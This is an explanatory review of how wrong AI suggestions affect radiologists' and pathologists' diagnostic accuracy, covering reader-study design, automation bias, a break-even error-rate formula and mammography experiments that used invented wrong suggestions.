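# How wrong AI suggestions affect the accuracy of radiologists and pathologists

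## How assisted reading works and how its accuracy is measured

Radiologists and pathologists diagnose disease by looking at images, and many now do so with the output of an AI system on the same screen. This is called assisted reading, and the reader (a radiologist, a pathologist or, in some breast screening programmes, a specially trained radiographer) makes the final decision. Unaided reading is the same task without the AI output.

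No AI system agrees with the reference diagnosis on every case, so some of its suggestions are wrong, and readers do not always notice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that very experienced radiologists put 82% of mammograms in the right category when a purported AI system suggested the right one and 46% when it suggested a wrong one. Both figures come from assisted reading, so they do not show how accurate the same radiologists would have been alone. Judging how much a wrong suggestion affects accuracy requires some familiarity with the reading task, the software and how researchers score the results.

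### What readers do

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman who has no symptoms. In the German programme, which *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes, it consists of four images, two views of each breast. The reader searches them for a short list of abnormalities. The standard vocabulary, the *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) from the American College of Radiology (ACR), covers masses, calcifications (specks of calcium), distorted tissue without a visible mass, and asymmetries between the breasts. Much of the skill lies in telling harmless abnormalities from dangerous ones. An asymmetry that appears in only one view, for instance, is often overlapping normal tissue. Dense tissue can also hide a small mass completely.

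The reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Readers also mark where the suspicious area lies. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025) explains that this lets colleagues who follow up the case understand the original reader's reasoning. Most European countries use double reading, according to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025). In Germany, two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. An error by one assisted reader in an experiment therefore does not necessarily mean that a screening programme would miss the cancer.

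Pathologists work with tissue, usually from a biopsy or an operation. A laboratory cuts the tissue into thin slices, stains them and mounts them on glass. A scanner can turn the glass slide into a whole-slide image, which the pathologist surveys at low magnification before zooming in on suspicious regions. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, lists four kinds of task for readers of medical images: detecting, classifying, grading and measuring. For a pathologist, these might mean finding a small deposit of cancer in a lymph node, naming the tumour type, judging how aggressive it looks, or estimating the share of cells that took up a stain. Grading and measuring don't have yes-or-no answers, so an AI suggestion can be wrong by a little or by a lot.

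### What the AI system shows them

Software has marked mammograms since 1998, when the older tools, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), arrived. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues from about a decade later, describes a program that placed marks, or prompts, on a digitised mammogram. The prompts drew attention to areas the reader might have overlooked, and the reader had to judge what they were. The market leader reportedly prompted up to 90% of cancers, but in one study it also placed an average of 2.06 prompts per case. At that rate, a thousand screening examinations would carry about two thousand prompts, and readers would have to dismiss nearly all of them because fewer than ten of the women would have cancer.

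Engineers of older tools largely chose which visual features the software should measure, whereas deep-learning systems learn their features from large collections of images with known outcomes. The Google system in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) learned from the data of 76,142 women. One component uses all four mammograms to make a prediction for the whole case. Another draws boxes around possible lesions in each view. A third combines the two outputs to score each box, and the highest box score becomes the score for the case. The display shows only the boxes that score above a fixed threshold, without their scores. A reader who sees no box cannot tell whether the system found nothing or found something that scored just below the threshold.

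Other products show the underlying score in more detail. The software in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a study from Singapore, gives each view a risk score from 0% to 100% and takes the highest as the patient's score. Some systems overlay a heatmap whose colours show which regions contributed most to the output. Others suggest a diagnostic category or, in pathology, a diagnosis, grade or percentage.

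A wrong suggestion is an AI output that disagrees with the reference diagnosis, and what counts as one depends on the form of the output. When the AI marks images, a false negative is a case with disease that it leaves unmarked or marks only in the wrong place, and a false positive is a case without disease that has any mark. By these definitions, the older CAD tools gave wrong suggestions for a great many healthy women. Current systems do so much less often, which plausibly makes each mark more persuasive and gives readers less practice at rejecting marks.

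### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

Sensitivity is the share of cases with disease that a reader or system calls positive. Specificity is the share of cases without disease that it calls negative. *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System* (2026) tested a mammography system in Japan on 676 breasts, of which 127 had cancer. The system flagged 100 of the 127 breasts with cancer, a sensitivity of 78.7%, and did not flag 493 of the 549 without cancer, a specificity of 89.8%.

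The chance that a particular positive call is right depends heavily on how common the disease is, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in which screening with AI support had a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5%. About 8 in every 1,000 women had a cancer detected at screening or in the interval that followed. For every 1,000 women, the readers therefore found about 6 cancers and recalled about 15 healthy women, so roughly three in ten recalls were correct. If half the women had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 98% of recalls correct.

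Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other. Suppose a reader rates five mammograms for suspicion on a 100-point scale, giving the two cancers 80 and 40 and the three normal cases 60, 20 and 10. If the reader recalls everything above 70, sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 100%. If the reader lowers the threshold to 30, they catch both cancers but also recall one healthy woman, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 67%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every threshold.

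The area under this curve, or AUC, summarises it in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with disease gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen case without it (ties count as half). In the example, pairing each cancer with each normal case gives six pairs. The cancer has the higher rating in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Japanese system had an AUC of 0.897.

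AUC is useful for comparing readers who differ in how cautious they are, but it can change even when no patient's care does. If AI output leads a reader to raise a cancer's rating from 75 to 95, above normal cases rated between those scores, the AUC goes up even though the reader would have recalled the patient anyway. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), nonbinding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration for makers of radiology detection software, therefore recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside an ROC measure. Both should come from an explicit decision, such as recall or no recall, not from the ratings.

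### BI-RADS categories

Many mammography experiments record a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) instead of a yes or no or a 100-point rating. The American College of Radiology's current version dates from 2025. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) report in *BI-RADS v2025* that the overall structure of the categories is unchanged, so results from earlier studies can still be interpreted using the current categories.

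| Category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Not applicable | More imaging, or comparison with earlier mammograms |
| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Tissue diagnosis |
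| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 4C | High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Tissue diagnosis |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Not applicable | Treatment |

At most 20 of every 1,000 findings that radiologists place in category 3 should turn out to be cancer, compared with between 100 and 500 of every 1,000 in category 4B.

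Some steps between categories matter more than others. Moving a finding from 2 to 3 brings an earlier check-up, and moving it from 3 to 4A brings a biopsy, but moving it from 1 to 2 changes nothing for the woman. Counting any departure from the correct category as an error will therefore produce lower accuracy figures, and possibly larger effects of wrong suggestions, than counting only wrong recall decisions, so the two kinds of percentage can't be used interchangeably.

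### How a reader study works

Researchers usually measure how AI output affects readers with a multiple-reader, multiple-case study. In its fullest form, every reader interprets every case twice, once unaided and once assisted. A British study from 2004 had 50 readers and 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, for a total of 18,000 readings. On average, computer-aided detection (CAD) made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. Alberdi and colleagues later reanalysed the data, separating the cases by whether the CAD prompts were correct, and found that correct prompts tended to help readers and incorrect ones tended to hinder them.

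Adding readers to a study does not make up for having few cases. Fifty people who look at the same difficult mammogram tend to be misled by the same feature, so a sound analysis has to account for variation among cases as well as among readers. This matters particularly for wrong suggestions. If the AI errs on only ten cases, adding readers does little to show how they would respond to its errors on other cases.

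A reader who remembers a case from the first session has an advantage in the second. The FDA recommends a washout interval of at least four weeks between sessions and describes a cross-over design that balances any remaining advantage between assisted and unaided reading. In this design, readers interpret half the cases unaided and half assisted in the first session, then swap the conditions in the second. This also cancels out the effect of all readers being sharper or more tired in one session.

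Every study also needs a reference diagnosis, the answer that counts as correct. For a mammogram, this may be a biopsy result or later examinations that confirm the woman was free of cancer. When no such test exists, researchers often rely on a panel of experts, who should not also be readers in the study. Panels can be wrong or divided, so some AI suggestions counted as wrong may be defensible.

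Finally, most studies use an enriched test set, with more disease or more AI errors than practice would contain. They more or less have to, because cancers that the AI misses are rare in ordinary screening. If the Japanese system's error rates held in ordinary screening, with 8 cancers per 1,000 women, it would falsely flag about 100 healthy women per 1,000 and miss fewer than 2 cancers. Researchers would need around 7,000 examinations to collect a dozen AI false negatives. The Japanese reader study instead used 40 cases, 21 of them malignant.

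In a study enriched with cancer cases, readers who notice that half the cases are cancers may become more willing to call the next one suspicious. They also know that no patient depends on their answer. The accuracy results are therefore best used to compare two reading conditions, not to predict accuracy in a clinic.

### When the AI output appears

With second-reader display, the reader interprets the image alone before the software shows its output, and can then revise the first answer or keep it. Researchers like this arrangement because it records both answers within minutes of each other, so they can see exactly which answers changed. However, the assisted answer benefits from extra time with the image, and a reader who knows that help is coming may put less effort into the first attempt. One remedy the FDA suggests is to withhold the AI output on a random fraction of cases and tell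 the reader this only after the first answer.

With concurrent display, the reader can see the AI's output at any point during the reading. A study needs a separate unaided session for comparison, because the reader never records an answer without access to that output.

AI-first display shows readers the AI's suggestion before they have formed their own view. The FDA guidance does not treat it as a separate scenario, and a concurrent product works the same way if its marks are already switched on when the case opens. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), an interview study about chest X-rays, many radiologists wanted to form an independent impression before consulting the AI, for instance with a heatmap they could switch on and off.

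### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself. It can cause errors of omission, such as failing to recall a woman with cancer for more tests because the AI did not mark the cancer, and errors of commission, such as recalling a healthy woman because the AI marked something harmless. Alberdi and colleagues use the term for situations in which people make more errors with a computer aid than without one. Others use it for the mental shortcut itself, which may do no harm as long as the computer is right.

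The idea comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) studied pilots flying simulated routes in airline-style cockpits with automated aids that sometimes failed. *Automation*, a report Skitka wrote for NASA, describes a related experiment from the late 1990s in which 80 students did a simplified flight task with 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had an automated aid, which failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. These students knew that the aid was fallible and that their other instruments were always accurate. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. But they responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 against 83.7.

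Anchoring, a concept from the general psychology of judgement, occurs when a suggestion pulls a person's answer closer to it than the evidence warrants. Suppose a pathologist working alone would estimate that 20% of the cells in a tumour are stained, which matches the reference count. The AI suggests 60%, and the pathologist settles on 35%. The pathologist may have examined the slide carefully, but the estimate is now 15 points too high. A study that records only whether the final answer matches the AI's would miss this error.

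## When wrong suggestions push assisted readers below unaided accuracy

A reader who follows many wrong suggestions may still be more accurate with the AI than without it, depending on how accurate they are alone and how much the AI's correct suggestions help. Published figures often cover only part of this comparison and are easy to mistake for one another.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

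The simplest figure to report is the gap in assisted readers' accuracy between cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, this gap was about 37 percentage points for very experienced radiologists. Sánchez calls this a fall, although both sets of readings were assisted.

The following rate is the share of wrong suggestions that match the reader's final answer, including cases the reader would have got wrong anyway. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues gave ten British screening readers a set of mammograms that included errors by a real AI system. With the AI marks on the screen, the typical reader recalled 61% of the healthy women whom the system had wrongly flagged, a following rate of 61%. The typical reader had recalled 79% of the same women when reading unaided, so readers were more accurate on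 these cases with the AI even though they matched most of its wrong flags.

The loss from wrong suggestions is unaided accuracy minus assisted accuracy, both measured on the cases where the AI is wrong. Both use the same cases, so case difficulty cancels out. The overall difference between assisted and unaided accuracy covers every case, so it also includes the benefit of correct suggestions.

In one experiment on chest X-rays, physicians did much worse when the AI was wrong than when it was right, but no worse than they did without it. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, asked 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, to choose a diagnosis from 14 options. Each physician saw 12 images, some with an AI diagnosis and some without, and the AI was right about two-thirds of them. When shown a plain AI diagnosis, physicians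 were right 64% of the time if the AI was right and 27% of the time if it was wrong, a gap as large as the one in the Dratsch experiment. Without any AI output, they scored 45% on the images the AI got right and 24% on the images it got wrong. The wrong diagnoses therefore caused no measurable loss of accuracy, since physicians scored 3 points higher with them than with no diagnosis.

The 37-point gap in assisted accuracy between cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong equals the 21-point gap in unaided accuracy, plus the 19-point gain from assistance on the first group, minus the 3-point gain on the second. Solomon and colleagues suggest that physicians trusted the AI too much, but they also note that the images it got wrong may have been harder, and their unaided figures fit that explanation better. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong, 27% assisted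 and 24% unaided, both run from about 10% to about 40%, so the experiment does not rule out a loss of several points.

Conversely, a reader can lose much accuracy on cases with wrong suggestions and still do better overall. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes that supposedly came from an AI, then read the same X-rays without boxes at least two weeks later. On 24 cases where the boxes were wrong, two radiologists scored the same in both sessions, but the third scored 62.5% without the boxes and 16.7% with them. Over the whole set, this third radiologist had higher sensitivity (80.8% against 79.2%) and specificity (81.7% against 63.3%) with the boxes. All three saw the boxes in the first session, so the order may explain some of the difference. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity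 for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result outside medicine, where people with assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

### Why case difficulty matters

AI systems and readers often make errors on the same images. In the British CAD data, Alberdi and colleagues found that the program tended to mark the cancers that readers would have recalled anyway and to miss the ones that readers also missed. This overlap limits both the benefit and the harm of a tool, because a correct mark adds little if the reader has already seen the cancer, and a missing mark does little harm if the reader would have overlooked it anyway.

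In newer systems, the overlap between the cancers that radiologists miss and those that AI misses seems to be only partial. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two deep-learning models on cancers from the Australian screening programme. Experts reviewed the women's earlier mammograms and judged that two radiologists had missed about a quarter of the cancers when they were already visible. The models detected slightly fewer of these missed cancers (83% and 80%) than of those the programme had not missed (90% and 87%).

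The overlap also limits the loss, because a wrong suggestion can't cost a reader a cancer they would have missed anyway. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026), an AI system would have ruled out 223 cancers at the chosen threshold. In ordinary practice, radiologists had missed 82 of them and recalled the other 141. Even if the radiologists had followed the AI every time, their accuracy on these cancers could have fallen by at most 141 out of 223, or 63 percentage points. Similarly, the gain from correct suggestions cannot exceed the reader's unaided error rate on those cases.

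*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compared decision aids that made human-like errors with aids that erred where people tend to be right. The second kind helped more on cases that people found hard, and slightly more overall. But it reduced people's accuracy on the cases they found easy, which they more often got right without help.

An AI whose information overlaps with a person's own can make that person's decisions worse, even if the person doesn't defer to it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines the AI's information with their own as if the two were independent. Even a weak AI improves the person's decisions when the overlap is small, but a weak AI makes them worse when the overlap is large, because the person in effect counts the same evidence twice. The more the information overlaps, the more capable the AI must be before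 it helps.

To tell whether wrong suggestions lowered readers' accuracy or the cases were just harder, a study therefore has to report unaided accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), current reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require any measure of how often clinicians and the AI err on the same case.

### The break-even error rate

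Let *e* be the share of cases on which the AI is wrong, *G* the gain on correct suggestions and *L* the loss on wrong ones. Assistance raises accuracy by *G* on a share 1 − *e* of the cases and lowers it by *L* on the remaining share *e*. The overall change in accuracy is therefore:

(1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*

Setting this to zero gives *G* = *e*(*G* + *L*), so the break-even error rate is:

*G* / (*G* + *L*)

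Assisted readers are less accurate than unaided ones when the AI's error rate is above the break-even rate. That rate is 50% if a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy as much as a correct one raises it, and 20% if it lowers accuracy four times as much. In the chest X-ray experiment by Solomon and colleagues, correct suggestions raised accuracy and wrong ones did not lower it, so assistance would help at any error rate below 100%.

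An AI that is more accurate than its user can still lower the user's accuracy. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives an example in which the user is right 60% of the time alone and the aid is right 70% of the time. The user accepts half of the aid's recommendations. After rejecting one, the user has less time to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time, so overall accuracy falls to 55%. Part of the harm comes from the time spent considering the advice. If the user accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and all cases are equally difficult, right advice raises accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 40. The break-even error rate is therefore 20%, but the aid is wrong 30% of the time.

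Real data can look much more favourable. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and colonoscopy but no radiology. Their estimates imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when it was wrong, so advice would reduce overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 51% of the time. The AI was wrong 23% of the time, which implies an overall improvement of about 3 points.

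Berger and colleagues also give a formula for the gain and the loss, which assumes that people change their answer only when the AI disagrees with it. The gain is the chance that a person would be wrong alone, multiplied by how often they switch to correct advice. The loss is the chance that they would be right alone, multiplied by how often they switch to wrong advice. In the pooled data, people adopted correct advice that contradicted them 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time.

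Suppose two readers both switch at these rates. One is right on 80% of cases alone, so the gain is 6.8 points, the loss is 16 points and break-even is about 30%. The other is right on 95% of cases alone, so the gain is only 1.7 points, the loss is 19 and break-even is about 8%. Break-even is lower for the better reader only because that reader has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose. Skilled readers may switch less often or be better at telling right advice from wrong. Still, the calculation fits a pattern in the British CAD data, where Alberdi and colleagues found that the program helped less sensitive readers with easier cancers and hindered more sensitive readers with difficult ones.

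### Break-even for sensitivity

The same formula works for sensitivity when applied only to cases with disease. The error rate then becomes the AI's miss rate, the share of cancers it fails to flag. The gain is the rise in readers' sensitivity on cancers the AI flags, and the loss is the fall on cancers it misses.

Taib and colleagues found that median sensitivity on cancers the AI missed was 71% unaided and 39% assisted, a loss of 32 points. If correct flags raised sensitivity by 5 points, the gains and losses would cancel out when the AI missed 13.5% of cancers, or 5 / (5 + 32). With a gain of 10 points, they would cancel out at 23.8%, or 10 / (10 + 32). Both gains are assumed for illustration.

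Actual miss rates are in the same range. Healthcare in Europe's *Reliability of mammography analysis* reports a commercial AI system's miss rates for three molecular types of breast cancer. According to the Radiological Society of North America, the researchers ran the system on mammograms from 1,082 women with 1,097 cancers. The table below applies the 32-point loss to these miss rates and to the one from the Japanese test described earlier.

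| Cancers | AI miss rate | Change in sensitivity, 5-point gain | Change in sensitivity, 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HER2-positive | 9% | +1.7 points | +6.2 points |
| Triple-negative | 14.5% | −0.4 points | +3.9 points |
| Luminal | 17.2% | −1.4 points | +2.8 points |
| All, Japanese test | 21.3% | −2.9 points | +1.1 points |

These figures show why the gain deserves as much attention as the loss. With a loss of this size, a 5-point difference in the gain determines whether readers find more cancers or fewer. The figures are not predictions, because the 32 points come from 14 missed cancers in one enriched test set, and other AI misses may be harder for readers to spot.

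Nearly all women who attend screening are healthy, so the AI's overall error rate there depends almost entirely on its false positives. A system can be wrong on 5% of all examinations and still miss 20% of cancers. Whether sensitivity will fall depends on how the 20%, rather than the 5%, compares with the break-even miss rate for cancers.

### A worked case from radiography

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly all the values required for the formula. The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. The researchers used 21 examinations of hands, arms and elbows from an Australian hospital, nine of which showed pathology. Their AI model had performed well on laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of these examinations, an error rate of 43%.

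In an online survey, each participant received three randomly assigned examinations. For each image, they said whether it showed pathology, saw the AI's heatmap, and answered again. After the last image, they saw the AI's verdict on the whole examination, with its confidence as a percentage, and gave a final answer.

Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points, from 49.2% to 62.6%, when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points, from 62.3% to 57.5%, when it was wrong. These directions come from the before-and-after accuracy figures. The column heading for the changes describes them as accuracy before the AI feedback minus accuracy after it, which would reverse the signs.

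| | Gain | Loss | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 13.4 points | 4.8 points | 74% |
| Students | 13.0 points | 9.6 points | 58% |
| Qualified radiographers | 14.7 points | 4.3 points | 77% |

Participants were more accurate overall with the AI's suggestions, even though 43% of them were wrong. At that error rate, the formula gives an improvement of 5.6 points across all participants. The paper's overall averages show a gain of 8.4 points, from 52.2% to 60.6%, so its subgroup figures don't exactly match its averages.

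Here too, the AI's errors fell on the easier examinations. Participants working alone scored 13 points higher on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. As a result, assisted accuracy differed by only 5 points between the two sets (62.6% against 57.5%), even though wrong suggestions did lower accuracy below the unaided level. Judged by the gap alone, the AI's errors would seem to matter far more in the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, which found no measurable loss.

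A break-even rate of 74% seems very high, and there are reasons to doubt it. Unaided accuracy was barely better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, which left plenty of room for gains. Participants used whatever device they had, and 43% used a mobile phone. The researchers also scored the unaided answers image by image but the final answers after participants had seen the whole examination, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra images. If these alone added 5 points, the AI's true gain would be 8.4 points and its true loss 9.8, and break-even would drop to 46%. For students it would drop to 35%, and the AI would have made them less accurate than they were without it.

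Rainey and colleagues report a statistically significant change when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong. The evidence that students are more vulnerable is therefore suggestive at best, though it fits with students saying that the AI's verdict had changed their answer 33% of the time, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers. The heatmap seems to have been less useful than the verdict. When the AI was right, accuracy did not change after the heatmap and rose only after the verdict. When the AI was wrong, accuracy had already fallen by 3.5 points after the heatmap.

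### Limits of the calculation

The formula is exact for the cases and readers used to measure the gain and the loss. Applying it to a different error rate assumes that readers would respond to each suggestion in the same way, which they probably wouldn't. In the radiography study, average trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale among both students and qualified radiographers. People who have just seen an AI fail repeatedly are likely to be warier than those who see it fail once a month.

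Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, and readers' accuracy rises by 5 points when it is right and falls by 16 points when it is wrong. The overall benefit is 0.8 points. If a new version halves the error rate and nothing else changes, the benefit rises to 2.9 points. But if readers come to rely on the better system and their loss doubles to 32 points, the benefit is only 1.3 points, and most of the improvement disappears.

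Readers do not necessarily become more cautious when an AI is less accurate. Alberdi and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers varied the accuracy of the marks on mammograms read by seven radiologists. When the marks were less accurate, the radiologists missed more cancers in the unmarked areas. The false marks may have distracted them. Readers may also learn, when most marks are false, to treat the absence of a mark as more informative than a mark, and then rely on it when the AI has missed a cancer. How much AI helps or harms readers' accuracy thus depends on the kinds of errors they encounter as well as the number, and Alberdi and colleagues think the share of cases with cancer probably matters too.

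Accuracy also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), radiologists assessed 758 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer, and discussed doubtful cases as they would in a screening programme. With AI support, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Overall accuracy improved by about 6 points because the radiologists raised 71 fewer false alarms, although they also found 23 fewer cancers. In the radiography study, the students' overall accuracy also rose, by 4.4 points, while their accuracy on examinations with pathology fell by 3.4.

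Whether such an exchange is worthwhile depends on how common the disease is and how bad each error would be. Among 1,000 women of whom 8 have cancer, a one-point gain in specificity prevents about 10 false alarms, while a one-point loss of sensitivity adds an average of 0.08 missed cancers. The loss would therefore outweigh the gain only if missing a cancer were more than 124 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. A programme that puts the ratio higher would reject an AI that makes this exchange, even though overall accuracy would rise.

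## Experiments that give radiologists invented wrong suggestions

An invented suggestion is one that experimenters write or alter and then present as AI output. This lets them choose which suggestions are wrong, and in which direction, without waiting for a real system to make enough errors. The radiologists usually believe the AI is real. Most of these experiments compare how radiologists perform with right and wrong suggestions, and only a few also record how the same radiologists perform without any.

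### Mammograms with the wrong BI-RADS category

Sánchez calls the study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from a purported AI system, which suggested a BI-RADS category for each. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

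| Group | Radiologists | Average time reading mammograms | Right category when the AI was right | Right category when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The times come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives longer averages of 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years, presumably counting all radiology experience. The "moderately experienced" group had been reading mammograms for only about a year, so most participants were close to beginners at this task.

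According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared performance with and without AI, so these percentages do not measure a loss of accuracy.

The wrong suggestions still very likely made the inexperienced radiologists less accurate. When the AI was wrong, these radiologists were right about 20% of the time, which is what someone would achieve by picking at random from categories 1 to 5. Unless they would have done no better than chance on the same mammograms without help, the suggestions lowered their accuracy. The size of the loss is unknown. It would be about 20 percentage points if they could have scored 40% without help, and about 50 points if they could have scored 70%. The very experienced radiologists lost accuracy only if they would have rated more than 45.5% of the same mammograms correctly without help. That seems likely for people with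 a decade of practice, but the experiment did not test it.

Correct suggestions probably account for part of the gap too. When the AI was right, radiologists with five months of mammography experience did almost as well as those with more than ten years. Unless the mammograms were easy, the less experienced radiologists would be unlikely to do that well without help. Their 60-point gap therefore probably reflects both a substantial gain from correct suggestions and a substantial loss from wrong ones.

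The inexperienced radiologists gave the system's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2. They were also the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high, with an average "degree of bias" of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced group. In practice, following such suggestions would tend to cause unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers.

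This experiment measured agreement on BI-RADS categories. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) explains that a BI-RADS category is not a diagnosis. The percentages therefore can't be converted into numbers of missed cancers.

Some of the same researchers ran a larger experiment online. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, asked 92 radiologists to rate each breast on 15 mammograms. Of the 30 suggestions, 8 were wrong, four too high and four too low. Six were off by one category, and the other two were off by two categories. The radiologists chose the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

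In this study, radiologists had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, and in 16% of tasks they didn't. In those tasks, 61% of their ratings were correct, which gives a rough idea of their accuracy without AI. If 61% applied to every case, correct suggestions would have raised accuracy by 17 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by 33, so the AI would help overall only if its error rate were below 34%. Its error rate was 27%, so it should have helped slightly. It apparently did, since radiologists who consulted it were right 65% of the time.

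However, the radiologists chose when to skip the AI. The correct answers they gave without it were mostly for breasts that were clearly normal or clearly abnormal. Without the AI, they might have scored below 61% on the breasts with wrong suggestions, in which case those suggestions lowered their score by less than 33 points.

### Suggestions shifted by one category

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues altered the output of a working AI model. Six breast radiologists at a single centre read the same 200 mammography examinations three times between March and June 2024, with at least a month between sessions. They worked first unaided, then with the AI's suggested category, and finally with the category and a heatmap. The researchers shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists.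 According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, they wanted the errors to be plausible.

The suggestion appeared before the radiologist had made a decision in half of the altered examinations, and after a first reading in the other half. The table shows how often the altered suggestion led to what the researchers classed as a biased decision.

| When the suggestion appeared | Category only | Category and heatmap |
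|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 36.1% (65 of 180 readings) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| After a first reading | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

The 36.1% is the rate at which radiologists followed the AI's wrong suggestions, and some of them might have chosen the same wrong category without the AI. Radiologists often differ by one category even without a suggestion. In the online experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 39% of the ratings made without consulting the AI were wrong. The radiologists in Milan were breast specialists and probably made fewer errors, but they probably still chose the AI's wrong category sometimes when working unaided. The researchers could estimate how often by looking up each radiologist's rating of the same examination in the unaided session.

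The 33.9% figure is better evidence of harm. It is meant to count cases in which a radiologist chose the right category and then revised it towards the AI's wrong one, so the radiologist had already got the answer right without the AI. If few radiologists moved from a wrong category to the right one, accuracy fell by about 34 points, which is close to the rough figure of 33 points from the online experiment.

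It is less clear whether assistance helped overall. On the unaltered examinations, accuracy rose 3.9 points, from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with the category and heatmap. With 30% of suggestions wrong, a loss of more than 9.1 points on the altered examinations would outweigh that gain. Even with heatmaps, radiologists revised a correct first answer in 17% of the relevant readings, so the loss may well have been larger than 9.1 points. But a one-category revision does not always change the diagnosis, so the revision rate and the accuracy figures may measure different kinds of error.

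The least experienced radiologists were the most susceptible. When the suggestion came first, they made biased decisions in 41.7% of altered cases (25 readings), compared with 30.0% (18 readings) for the most experienced. Each group had only two radiologists, so one unusually trusting person could account for the difference.

The heatmap result calls for caution because the heatmap session always came last, when the radiologists were seeing each examination for the third time. Also, the adjusted odds ratio for biased decisions when the AI came first was 0.56, which would lower a rate of 36.1% to about 24%, not 18%.

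Another problem is that the researchers altered the categories, while the heatmaps came from the AI model. If a heatmap still reflected the model's original assessment, it could have contradicted the false category and helped the radiologist reject it. When a real system makes a mistake, its heatmap is more likely to highlight the feature that caused the mistake.

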